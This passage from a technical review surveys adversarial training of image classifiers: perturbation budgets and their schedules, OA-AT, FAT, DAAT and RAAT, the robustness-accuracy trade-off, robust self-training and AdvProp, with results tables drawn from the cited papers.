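The published scores are also weak evidence about adversarial training because of the settings they come from. In the collection by Eddoubi and colleagues, the true label is whether an AI system generated the image, and no perturbation can change an image's origin. The detectors they attacked had not been adversarially trained, so the perturbations probably resemble the noise that ordinary networks produce.

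LPIPS and SSIM can still help find the most distorted samples or compare two attacks on the same model. To learn whether a training budget preserves labels, researchers have to show people the perturbed images without the originals and ask what they see. Those images should come from the network under training, including its last and most robust stage, when invalid samples are most likely.

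## Fitting the perturbation size to the example and the stage of training

Adversarial training normally applies one budget to every image in every epoch (pass through the training data). If 8/255 already changes what some images show, a larger budget should do more harm. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured how much more by training a small CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, at 8/255 and 16/255 with several methods. These included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds a step to TRADES that shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update, and friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops each attack early.

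| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

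GAMA is a strong gradient attack with 100 steps. Doubling the perturbation size in PGD training adds 11 points of accuracy against the larger attack, but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and accuracy at 8/255 by two. The advice of Sridhar and colleagues to train above the expected attack size therefore does not hold for an increase this large. Even a modest increase helped little under AutoAttack. Training at 10/255 gave 48.7% accuracy at 8/255, practically the same as training at 8/255.

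TRADES gets worse on every measure, including robustness to attacks of the size used in training. This may be partly because its training attack is weak. Addepalli and colleagues found it less effective than an attack that maximises the ordinary classification loss.

They attribute the fall in clean accuracy to labels that conflict with the perturbed images. In their example, an attack at 16/255 makes a picture of a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label remains "frog", which makes real deer harder to recognise.

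### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) to train at up to 16/255 without forcing every perturbed image to keep its original label. It builds on AWP and runs for 110 epochs on ResNet-18:

1. For the first quarter of training, the budget stays at 4/255 and each attack takes five steps.
2. The budget then rises linearly until it reaches 16/255 in the last epoch, and attacks take ten steps. Up to 12/255, every perturbed image has to match the model's prediction for the clean image, as in TRADES.
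3. Above 12/255, in the last quarter, training alternates between a softened target for images that may have changed class and an attack designed to preserve the class.

For the softened target, PGD computes a perturbation δ′ with a budget of 24/255, large enough for a robust network to make an image resemble another class. The method then cuts this perturbation back to the current budget and trains on the result. The target is a mixture of two predictions:

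target = w · f(x) + (1 − w) · f(x + δ′)

The weight w falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter. Suppose the model gives the clean image a 90% probability of "frog" and 2% of "deer", and the strongly perturbed image 20% and 70%. With w = 0.8, the target is 76% "frog" and about 16% "deer". The model should still predict "frog", but its output may reflect the deer-like features.

On the alternate batches, the attack maximises

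L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

where λ rises from 0 to 1. The penalty steers the attack away from changes that alter the image's appearance, so the target can remain the clean prediction. The usual version of LPIPS, based on AlexNet, did not work here. It gave similar scores to the noise-like perturbations of ordinary networks and the class-changing ones of robust networks. An adversarially trained network separated the two, so OA-AT computes LPIPS with a running average of the network in training.

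Addepalli and colleagues tuned the competing methods to a clean accuracy of about 80% on ResNet-18, which meant training them at budgets of 8/255 to 11/255. AWP was the strongest of these:

| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.2% | 50.9% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 23.1% |
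| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.3% | 58.0% | 26.6% |

OA-AT thus improves robustness at both attack sizes with almost no loss of clean accuracy and takes no longer to train than AWP. Compared with PGD training at 16/255, its accuracy is four points lower against the larger attack and 15 points higher on clean images. It also did better than AWP on CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

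### Can the model's prediction replace a human label?

The softened target assumes that when a strong attack makes the model predict "deer", a person would also see some resemblance to a deer. Addepalli and colleagues collected no human labels to check this.

The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues gives it some support, since perturbations of roughly comparable size, generated with a robust network, usually changed the category people chose. But the photographs they used were much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

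The main difficulty is that the model's prediction changes more often than the true label, because an attack is designed to change the prediction and can succeed whether or not the picture looks different to a person. At 16/255, AutoAttack changes the finished ResNet-18's prediction on more than 70% of the images that the model classifies correctly when clean. Addepalli and colleagues describe 16/255 as a budget at which some images look partly changed and others do not. If the model's predictions were a reliable substitute for a human's, most of these images would look like another class.

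OA-AT limits the damage by giving that answer a weight of at most 0.2. The softened target could also help by making the model less confident on images near a decision boundary, regardless of what people see in them. Replacing the model's answer with a random wrong class would be one way to separate the two explanations.

The evidence for the LPIPS penalty is also indirect. Addepalli and colleagues prove that some λ is large enough for the attack to preserve the true label. But a large enough penalty keeps the attack from changing the image much, so the proof gives little evidence that λ = 1 is sufficient. Their sample images at λ = 1 do look more like the originals, and at higher values the attack often failed to fool the model.

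A test based on contrast is more informative. Addepalli and colleagues judged by eye that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. They sorted the test images into ten groups by contrast, and OA-AT's lead over AWP was larger in the high-contrast groups. This fits the idea that OA-AT mainly improves robustness on images that keep their labels, though human raters would still have to confirm which images those are.

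### Raising the budget during training

The rising budget turns out to matter more for clean accuracy than the special treatment of labels. Addepalli and colleagues removed parts of OA-AT on ResNet-18 and measured robustness with GAMA:

| Training at up to 16/255 | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Rising budget | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising budget, softened target and LPIPS penalty | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

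The schedule alone recovers 5.5 of the 8.6 points of clean accuracy without changing any targets, so label conflict is probably not the only problem with a large fixed budget. The comparison can't show how much each cause contributes, because the schedule also keeps the budget below 8/255, where fewer images change class, for half of training. The softened target and the penalty add another three points of clean accuracy but reduce accuracy against attacks at 16/255 by two points.

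A fixed budget can do much more harm when training starts from an existing model. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained on large datasets without adversarial perturbations and adapted them to smaller tasks, such as telling apart car models or aircraft variants. With ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With adversarial training at a fixed 4/255, one network took about 25 of its 50 epochs to exceed 5% accuracy on cars, and more than 30 on aircraft. The longer this delay lasted, the worse the final model was.

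Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the network learn the task first. If ε is the target budget, the budget in epoch t of 50 is

- 0 while t is below 12
- ε · (t − 12)/25 from epoch 12 to epoch 37
- ε from epoch 37 onwards.

Across six networks and five datasets, the schedule gave higher clean accuracy than a fixed budget in all 30 combinations, at both 4/255 and 8/255. Robust accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD improved in 21 combinations at 4/255 and 27 at 8/255 (28 according to the paper's text). The gains persisted under AutoAttack, which Ngnawé and colleagues ran on one network, a Swin transformer. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

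| Dataset and budget | Fixed budget | Epsilon-Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, 4/255 | 60.2% / 29.9% | 84.7% / 42.0% |
| Cars, 8/255 | 6.5% / 2.4% | 78.0% / 22.9% |
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 7.7% / 3.3% | 73.8% / 31.4% |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 4.2% / 0.8% | 69.2% / 21.5% |

These differences are large because training at a fixed budget almost failed in three of the four cases. When the pretrained network was already robust, the schedule still raised clean accuracy but often reduced robustness. A robust Swin fine-tuned on aircraft at a fixed 4/255 reached 74.0% clean accuracy and 56.5% accuracy under adaptive PGD. With the schedule, it reached 77.2% and 49.9%. The non-robust Swin reached only 32.0% under the same attack with the schedule, so a developer with access to a robust network should start from that.

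The perturbation budget has to increase gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained on clean car images for 12 epochs and then switched straight to a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy ended at 1.9%. Drawing a random budget between 0 and 4/255 for each epoch did better than a fixed budget but worse than the gradual schedule. On aircraft images, random budgets gave 30.1% clean accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the schedule. With random budgets, large perturbations could still appear before the network had learned the task.

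Random budgets are sometimes a reasonable choice. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) mixes clean images with images perturbed at several budgets, and varies how often the clean ones appear. Doubling the sampling weight of clean images on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy slightly, to 92.8% in a ResNet-18 and 94.6% in a wider network. Accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 rose by 1.4 points in the ResNet-18 but fell by 1.6 in the wider network, so the effect on robustness was inconsistent.

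Whether a schedule helps networks trained from scratch depends on the architecture and the budget. Ngnawé and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gradually increasing the perturbation size helped vision transformers but did little for residual networks such as ResNet-18. One earlier method showed gains only at 24/255. Addepalli and colleagues gained 5.5 points on a ResNet-18, which fits this pattern because their target of 16/255 is twice the usual budget.

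### Stopping the attack early

A schedule treats all images alike at any given point in training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced FAT, which adapts the attack to the current model's prediction for each image. PGD runs until the model misclassifies the perturbed image, then takes τ more steps and stops. If the model never misclassifies the image, PGD uses all its steps, usually ten. Setting τ to ten gives ordinary PGD training.

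Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that full-strength attacks push images far across the decision boundary. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the inner-layer outputs for the two classes were well separated on clean images and heavily mixed after 20 PGD steps. They stayed mostly separate when the attack on each image stopped as soon as the network misclassified it.

This also schedules the number of attack steps automatically. Early in training, one or two steps fool the model, and attacks need more steps as it becomes more robust. The shorter attacks also save computation. Values of τ from 0 to 3 are enough in practice, because beyond about 2, clean accuracy kept falling while robust accuracy levelled off.

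On a wide CIFAR-10 network, FAT at 8/255 reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Raising FAT's maximum training perturbation to 16/255 gave 87.0% and 49.9%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy, but training without adversarial examples reaches about 95% on this dataset.

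The larger budget did not bring the same benefit in the AutoAttack tests by Addepalli and colleagues, who used a smaller network. Raising FAT's training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy against attacks at 8/255 from 48.1% to 47.3%. At a training budget of 16/255, FAT kept ten points more clean accuracy than PGD training but was four points less robust to attacks of that size. Early stopping thus reduces the loss of clean accuracy from a large training budget, but it also reduces robustness.

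The stopping signal also can't detect when a perturbation changes the class that people see. If a perturbed frog looks like a deer to people but the model still classifies it as a frog, FAT detects no mistake and continues the attack. The signal can only keep a perturbation from going far past the model's own decision boundary.

### A separate budget for each image

Data-Adaptive Adversarial Training (DAAT) adjusts the budget itself. Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, criticise FAT for relying on a model that has trained on perturbed images and may have adapted to them. DAAT instead uses a second classifier, the calibration network, which learns only from clean images. For each perturbed image, it compares the calibration network's highest class probability with the probability of the correct label. The difference s measures how far the image has crossed into another class.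 The image's budget in the next epoch is

new budget = min(ε, (ρ/s) · old budget)

where ρ is the permitted difference. Suppose the current budget is 8/255 and ρ is 0.2. If the calibration network gives "deer" 60% and the correct label "frog" 20%, s is 0.4 and the budget halves to 4/255. If s later falls to 0.1, the budget doubles again, up to the limit ε. Yang and Xu start with ρ = 0.05 and raise it to 0.2 and then 0.3 late in training, so DAAT includes a schedule too.

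The calibration network is only partly independent of the network under adversarial training, because it has its own final classifier but takes its features from that network. It also has the same limitation as FAT, since it can shrink a perturbation budget only when its own prediction changes.

Yang and Xu also plotted the sizes of the perturbations used in training. With both standard training and FAT, the sizes were at the edge of the budget, despite FAT's early stopping. With DAAT, they were spread over the whole permitted range.

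DAAT gives the smallest perturbations to images near a decision boundary, whereas some earlier methods gave these images extra weight because they were assumed to contribute most to robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Robust Alignment* by identifying the correctly classified CIFAR-10 training images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could flip. Reducing the perturbations of these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero, barely changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images did substantial damage. These results support using smaller perturbations for images near the boundary, but not for the whole dataset.

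Their method, RAAT, gives these fragile images a fixed, reduced budget. It adds a second loss term that mixes two perturbed versions of an image and requires the model's prediction to match the corresponding mixture of its clean predictions. Both studies compared their methods with standard PGD training on ResNet-18, at a budget of about 8/255:

| Study | Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
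| Yang and Xu | PGD, fixed budget | 84.7% | 43.7% |
| Yang and Xu | FAT | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Yang and Xu | DAAT | 88.3% | 44.3% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | PGD, fixed budget | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |

The gains persist under AutoAttack, but they are small. DAAT mainly improves clean accuracy, by almost four points. Its robustness gain of 0.7 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.4 points that Wang, Ye and colleagues measured over three runs of standard training. RAAT's gain of 1.2 points is more convincing, but its extra loss term may account for part of it. An existing method with a similar term but no reduced budgets reached 47.7%, which differs from RAAT's result by no more than the variation between runs.

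Yang and Xu also let budgets grow to 1.25 times the usual limit for images that were hard to attack. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.9% to 51.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. This suggests that the standard budget is too small to be useful for some images, although PGD figures alone can overstate gains in robustness.

That caution applies particularly to methods that treat each image differently. Wang, Ye and colleagues collected AutoAttack results for several older methods of this kind on a similar network. MMA, which sets a separate budget for each image, had a high clean accuracy of 85.5% but only 37.2% under AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MAIL, which give more weight to images near the decision boundary, scored 37.7% and 39.6% under AutoAttack. By contrast, AWP, which treats all images alike, scored 50.1%.

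## Effects on accuracy on unperturbed images

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and smaller and better-timed perturbations usually recover only part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% when trained with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with about 95% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* reports that the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, fell from 81.7% to 78.2% when it trained only on perturbed images.

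In other experiments, training with perturbed samples raised clean accuracy on Goodfellow and colleagues' digits and in the language models trained with FreeLB. In the same ImageNet study, it also raised clean accuracy for every EfficientNet once the loss included clean images again and the network processed clean and perturbed images separately.

Invalid samples account for some of the lost accuracy, especially at perturbation budgets like 16/255, but a perturbed sample can raise the error on clean images even when its label is correct.

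### How a correctly labelled sample can do harm

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) demonstrated this with a regression problem small enough to solve by hand. A linear model predicts a number from three inputs as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. The true rule is also linear and the data contain no noise, so a perfect model exists. When there are fewer examples than weights, many models fit the training data exactly, and training picks the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length.

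Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 2).

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 2. It sets θ₃ to 2 and leaves the other two weights free, so they stay at zero. The model learns (0, 0, 2).
2. Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, y = 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest solution splits this evenly. The model learns (0.5, 0.5, 2).
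3. The first weight is now off by 0.5 instead of 1. But the second weight, which happened to be right before, is also off by 0.5.

The extra example's effect on the test error depends on how large x₂ usually is relative to x₁. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the averages of x₁² and x₂² in the test data, and assume the inputs are uncorrelated. The expected squared error is λ₁ without the extra example and (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 with it. The extra example therefore halves the error if λ₂ equals λ₁, but increases it if λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. If λ₂ is ten times λ₁, the error is 2.75 times what it was.

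The added example is a new input, but adding a perturbed copy of an existing one can also increase the clean error. Suppose y = x₂, and the only training example is (1, 1, 1) with y = 1. The minimum-norm solution gives each weight one third. If we add a copy in which only x₁ has changed, still correctly labelled 1, the model must set the first weight to zero to fit both examples, and the other two weights rise to one half. The first weight is now correct, and changes to x₁ no longer affect the model's output. But the model relies more on x₃, which is also irrelevant, so the clean error rises if x₃ varies a lot in the test data. For example, if the mean squares of the three inputs are 1, 1 and 10, the error rises from 1.67 to 2.75.

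Raghunathan and colleagues derived an exact formula for how adding any set of correctly labelled examples changes clean error. One term gives the benefit in the directions that the extra data correct, and a second can be negative when the correction disturbs other directions. The extra data never increase clean error if they determine all the weights, or if errors in every direction count equally in the test. The harm arises because training minimises the length of the weight vector, while the test counts each error according to how much the inputs vary in that direction.

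They illustrate the same mechanism with a curve fitted to points on a staircase. A straight line through a few points follows the staircase fairly well. Adding perturbed copies of the training points forces the curve to be flat around each point, as the staircase is. The smoothest curve that does this fits the local detail but strays far from the overall trend where points are sparse.

This explanation comes from a regression with three weights, but it can also be tested on deep networks, which are much more complex. If the harm comes from having too few examples to determine the weights, more data should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they increased the number of labelled images.

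### Robust self-training

Their remedy needs more images but no more labels. Robust self-training is a method that several groups had introduced in 2019 to raise robust accuracy, among them Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large pool of unlabelled images.
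3. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss on the clean images and a loss on perturbed versions of them.

The unlabelled images show which inputs are common. On those inputs, the clean loss keeps the new model close to the ordinary one, so the model has to become robust through changes that have little effect on its predictions for common inputs. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the new model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and that label-preserving perturbations do not increase it.

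For CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255, and tested with a 20-step gradient attack:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
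| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both versions of robust self-training improve both clean and robust accuracy, which is rare in this literature. With PGD, robust self-training recovers 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that plain PGD training had lost. But the extra images also help an ordinary model, and the robust model is still 4.6 points behind ordinary self-training. The guarantee for linear regression therefore does not fully extend to a deep network at this budget. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, more cautiously reports that self-training "mostly" removes the loss in the staircase problem.

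At small perturbation budgets, Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training without the extra images, at every size of labelled training set they tried.

### Predictive but fragile features

Another explanation for the lower accuracy is that the faint patterns in the data that ordinary networks use can predict the label well. A robust network has to do without these patterns, so it loses information about the label.

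A numerical example, modelled on one that Tsipras and colleagues published in 2019, shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose one clear feature gives the right class 90% of the time, and 1,000 faint features are each shifted towards the right class by a tenth of their own standard deviation. Each faint feature is nearly useless alone, but their sum lies about 3.2 standard deviations on the correct side, so a classifier that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each faint feature by two tenths of a standard deviation reverses every shift and makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the clear feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack. No amount of training data would change this, which is the main difference from the regression example.

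Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for such features in five sets of small medical images, including tissue samples, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They followed a procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had devised for ordinary photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image it classifies correctly, pick another class at random and compute a perturbation of at most 4/255 that makes the network predict that class.
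3. Label the perturbed image with the new class. To a specialist, the image looks unchanged and the label looks wrong.
4. Train a second network on these images only, and test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

The visible content of the new training images has no connection to their labels, so the second network can beat chance only by using the faint patterns. It did so on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, the tissue images, it reached 59.2%, where guessing gives 11%. On the X-rays it reached 81.6%, where guessing gives 50%. (All these figures are averages over classes, because some classes are much larger than others.)

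Mouton and colleagues then trained networks with TRADES at 4/255 to discourage the use of fragile features. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points, including drops from 88.6% to 76.1% on the PathMNIST tissue images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on the retinal scans. On images with noise, blur and similar damage, the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary ones, scoring 45.8% against 24.9% on tissue images and 60.9% against 27.7% on retinal scans. The X-rays were the only exception. Fragile features apparently help only when new images closely resemble the training images.

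Doubling the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on unperturbed images only slightly further. Most of the drop in accuracy had therefore already occurred at 4/255, a size at which few people would expect a perturbation to change a diagnosis.

The experiment shows that fragile patterns carry information about the class, but losing them may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, since adversarial training is also a harder fitting problem. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the drop to features that adversarial training has difficulty learning. It reports better clean and robust accuracy with training labels designed to guide the model correctly and make the task easier.

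### Would an ideal classifier still have to choose?

With unlimited data, the loss in accuracy should vanish if it comes from a shortage of examples, but remain if it comes from fragile features. Raghunathan and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They reason that people easily recognise slightly perturbed images, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist.

That argument has limits. Participants in Bartoldson and colleagues' study misclassified many CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, so human vision is not fully robust at the usual budget. And human performance shows only that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person. An ordinary network may get its last few points of clean accuracy from patterns that people can't use.

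For problems with two classes, *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the decision boundaries of the most accurate classifier and the classifier with the lowest error under attacks of size up to ε. It puts no limit on the complexity of either classifier, but assumes that the two classes become clearly unequal in frequency away from the most accurate classifier's boundary. The distance is at most a constant times √ε if this boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. In general, neither bound can shrink faster as ε decreases.

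For small ε, a sufficiently flexible robust classifier need not, in principle, be very different from the most accurate one. But the result concerns the position of the decision boundary, not the share of images misclassified, and the constant typically grows with the number of input values. With a finite training set, the proof also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and a perturbation limit of 8/255, that is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ examples, ignoring constants, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any dataset that could be collected.

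Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that some loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs can remain. They consider a small region of the input space where one class is slightly more common, surrounded by inputs where the other class is more common. A classifier that gives the whole region the surrounding label misclassifies part of it, which lowers that accuracy. If the classifier instead predicts the region's more common class, every input near the edge is open to attack. This vulnerability gets worse as the region gets smaller relative to the attack.

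They assume that the probability of each class changes with the input at a limited rate, that only a limited share of inputs are close to a toss-up, and that the inputs fill the whole space fairly evenly. Under these conditions they calculate how low the error under an l2 attack of radius r can be for a given allowance of extra clean error. The trade-off curve applies when the class probabilities are fairly rough. In one of their examples there is a single input, and the extra error under attack behaves as follows, up to constant factors and leaving out the error from limited data:

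| Allowed extra clean error e | Extra error under attack | With r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| below r^1.5 | r^0.5 | e below 0.1%: 10% |
| between r^1.5 and r^0.75 | r / e^(1/3) | e of 0.8%: 5% |
| above r^0.75 | r^0.75 | e above 3.2%: 3.2% |

In the middle range, giving up eight times as much clean accuracy halves the extra error under attack. Beyond that range, giving up more clean accuracy doesn't reduce this error further. Zhang, Peng and Yang also prove that, for a range of attack sizes, no method can achieve the best possible rate of learning for both clean and attacked inputs at once. The penalty can be mild, though. In the same example, with r shrinking as the data grow, the penalty increases with the 24th root of the number of examples, so it is a factor of about 1.8 for a million examples.

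The results are compatible because they apply to different situations. Morris and colleagues fix one problem with a well-behaved boundary and consider smaller and smaller attacks, whereas Zhang, Peng and Yang choose the worst problem for each attack size, with islands that shrink as the attack does. Neither paper shows which situation is closer to photographs, and both study the best possible classifiers rather than networks trained by gradient descent.

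### Limited data or limited capacity

Many researchers reply that the observed loss of accuracy comes from the limits of current models and is not inherent to robustness. Nakkiran, whose work Morris and colleagues discuss, described a problem that no linear classifier can solve both accurately and robustly, although a more complex one can. On this view, a robust boundary is more complicated, and a small network can't represent it. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise even randomly labelled images. But fitting the training set is a weaker requirement than finding a robust boundary that also works on new images.

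Results on CIFAR-10 partly support the reply. Larger networks and generated training images have raised the clean accuracy of the best robust model six points above that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Ordinary models have also improved, so the gap between the two at 8/255 has narrowed only from about eight points to six.

A developer who has no attacker to worry about can avoid the question by using smaller perturbations and keeping clean images in the loss.

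### AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* applies its method, AdvProp, to ImageNet. The researchers, at Google and Johns Hopkins University, suspected that clean and perturbed images act like two different kinds of data, and that a network trained on one kind does poorly on the other. They first tried training on perturbed images for 175 epochs and then finishing on clean ones. EfficientNet-B3 came within 0.2 points of its accuracy under ordinary training, and the larger B7 improved on its own by 0.3 points. The larger network had evidently learned something useful from the perturbed images, but the later training on clean images might have overwritten part of it.

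AdvProp therefore trains on both kinds at once and keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for each, as Xie and Yuille did in their robust networks. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Compute a PGD perturbation for every image, with the network using an auxiliary set of normalisation statistics.
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the main statistics, and the perturbed images with the auxiliary ones.
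3. Add the two losses with equal weight, and update the network. All other layers are common to both kinds of image.

At test time, the developer discards the auxiliary statistics and uses only the main ones. Since AdvProp is not designed to resist attacks, the developer can treat every test image as clean. The auxiliary statistics add about 0.5% to the number of parameters in B7, only during training.

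The best budget depends on the size of the network:

| Training budget (l∞) | B0 | B3 | B4 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.3% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| 1/255 | 77.6% | 81.8% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| 2/255 | 77.4% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| 3/255 | 77.3% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| 4/255 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 85.2% |

B0, the smallest network, is most accurate with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and at 4/255 it is less accurate than with ordinary training. B7's accuracy improves up to 4/255 and is 85.3% at 6/255. The number of attack steps also increases with the budget, from one to five to seven, so the table does not isolate the effect of the budget. Removing the limit on the perturbation while keeping five steps of 1/255 makes almost no difference.

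These effects are small. A tenth of a point is 50 of the 50,000 test images, so B7's slightly higher accuracy at 4/255 than at 3/255 means little by itself. B0's half-point drop is more convincing, and so is the steady rise in the best budget as the networks get larger, across all eight sizes. That rise fits the capacity argument, since a small network that has to handle strongly perturbed images has less capacity left for clean ones.

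The separate statistics matter most for small networks and for ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks. With a budget of 4/255, the clean accuracies were:

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

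Ordinary mixed training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raises it by 0.4. In B7, mixed training works nearly as well without separate statistics for clean and adversarial images. To measure how differently a trained network treats the two kinds of image, the team classified clean images using the auxiliary statistics instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in B0 but only 1.9 in B7, so the larger network had come closer to a single representation for both.

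The separation may also let the network keep using fragile features where they help. The main statistics are computed only from clean images, so training does not force the route that uses them to be robust. The perturbed images still shape the filters that both routes share. The team did not test this explanation directly.

The gains are larger on difficult images. On ImageNet-C, AdvProp lowered B7's mean corruption error from 59.4 to 52.9. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that are unusually hard to classify, it raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. B0's error on ImageNet-C fell by 4.5 points, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by only 0.4 points. On these datasets, separate statistics help even the largest network. With shared statistics, B7 had a mean corruption error of 56.0 on ImageNet-C and an accuracy of 40.4% on ImageNet-A.

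Earlier work on ImageNet had always found that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The AdvProp team attribute this to those studies' weaker networks and their budget of 16/255, four times the one used in AdvProp. A larger perturbation moves the images further from clean ones, and a weaker network is less able to handle the difference. The budget is only part of the explanation, since mixed training with shared statistics lowered clean accuracy even for ResNet-200 at 4/255. It is unclear why EfficientNets do better.

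### Pyramid adversarial training

AdvProp depends on batch normalisation, which vision transformers don't have. These networks cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) found another way to raise vision transformers' clean accuracy with mixed training.

They wanted perturbations that are large but leave the object recognisable. Brightening a photograph changes every pixel value a lot but leaves the object easy to recognise, whereas equally large changes that vary from pixel to pixel can make it unrecognisable. Their perturbation is therefore a sum of three layers. In the coarsest layer, all pixels in a 32 by 32 square shift together by up to 120/255 in each colour channel. In the middle layer, squares of 16 by 16 pixels shift by up to 60/255. In the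 finest layer, each pixel changes independently by up to 6/255. PGD adjusts all three layers at once.

Two further details were important. When the attack simply raised the loss on the true label, the transformers learned to infer the label from the perturbation, the same shortcut Kurakin and colleagues saw with FGSM. Herrmann and colleagues avoided this by perturbing each image towards a random class. They also made dropout turn off the same random units for an image and its perturbed copy. Otherwise, the perturbed images would train the complete network, which is used at test time, while the clean images would train only random parts of it.

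They trained ViT-B/16, a standard mid-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet with RandAugment:

| Perturbation in training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 52.5 | 17.5% |
| Random, three layers | 80.1% | 52.5 | 19.2% |
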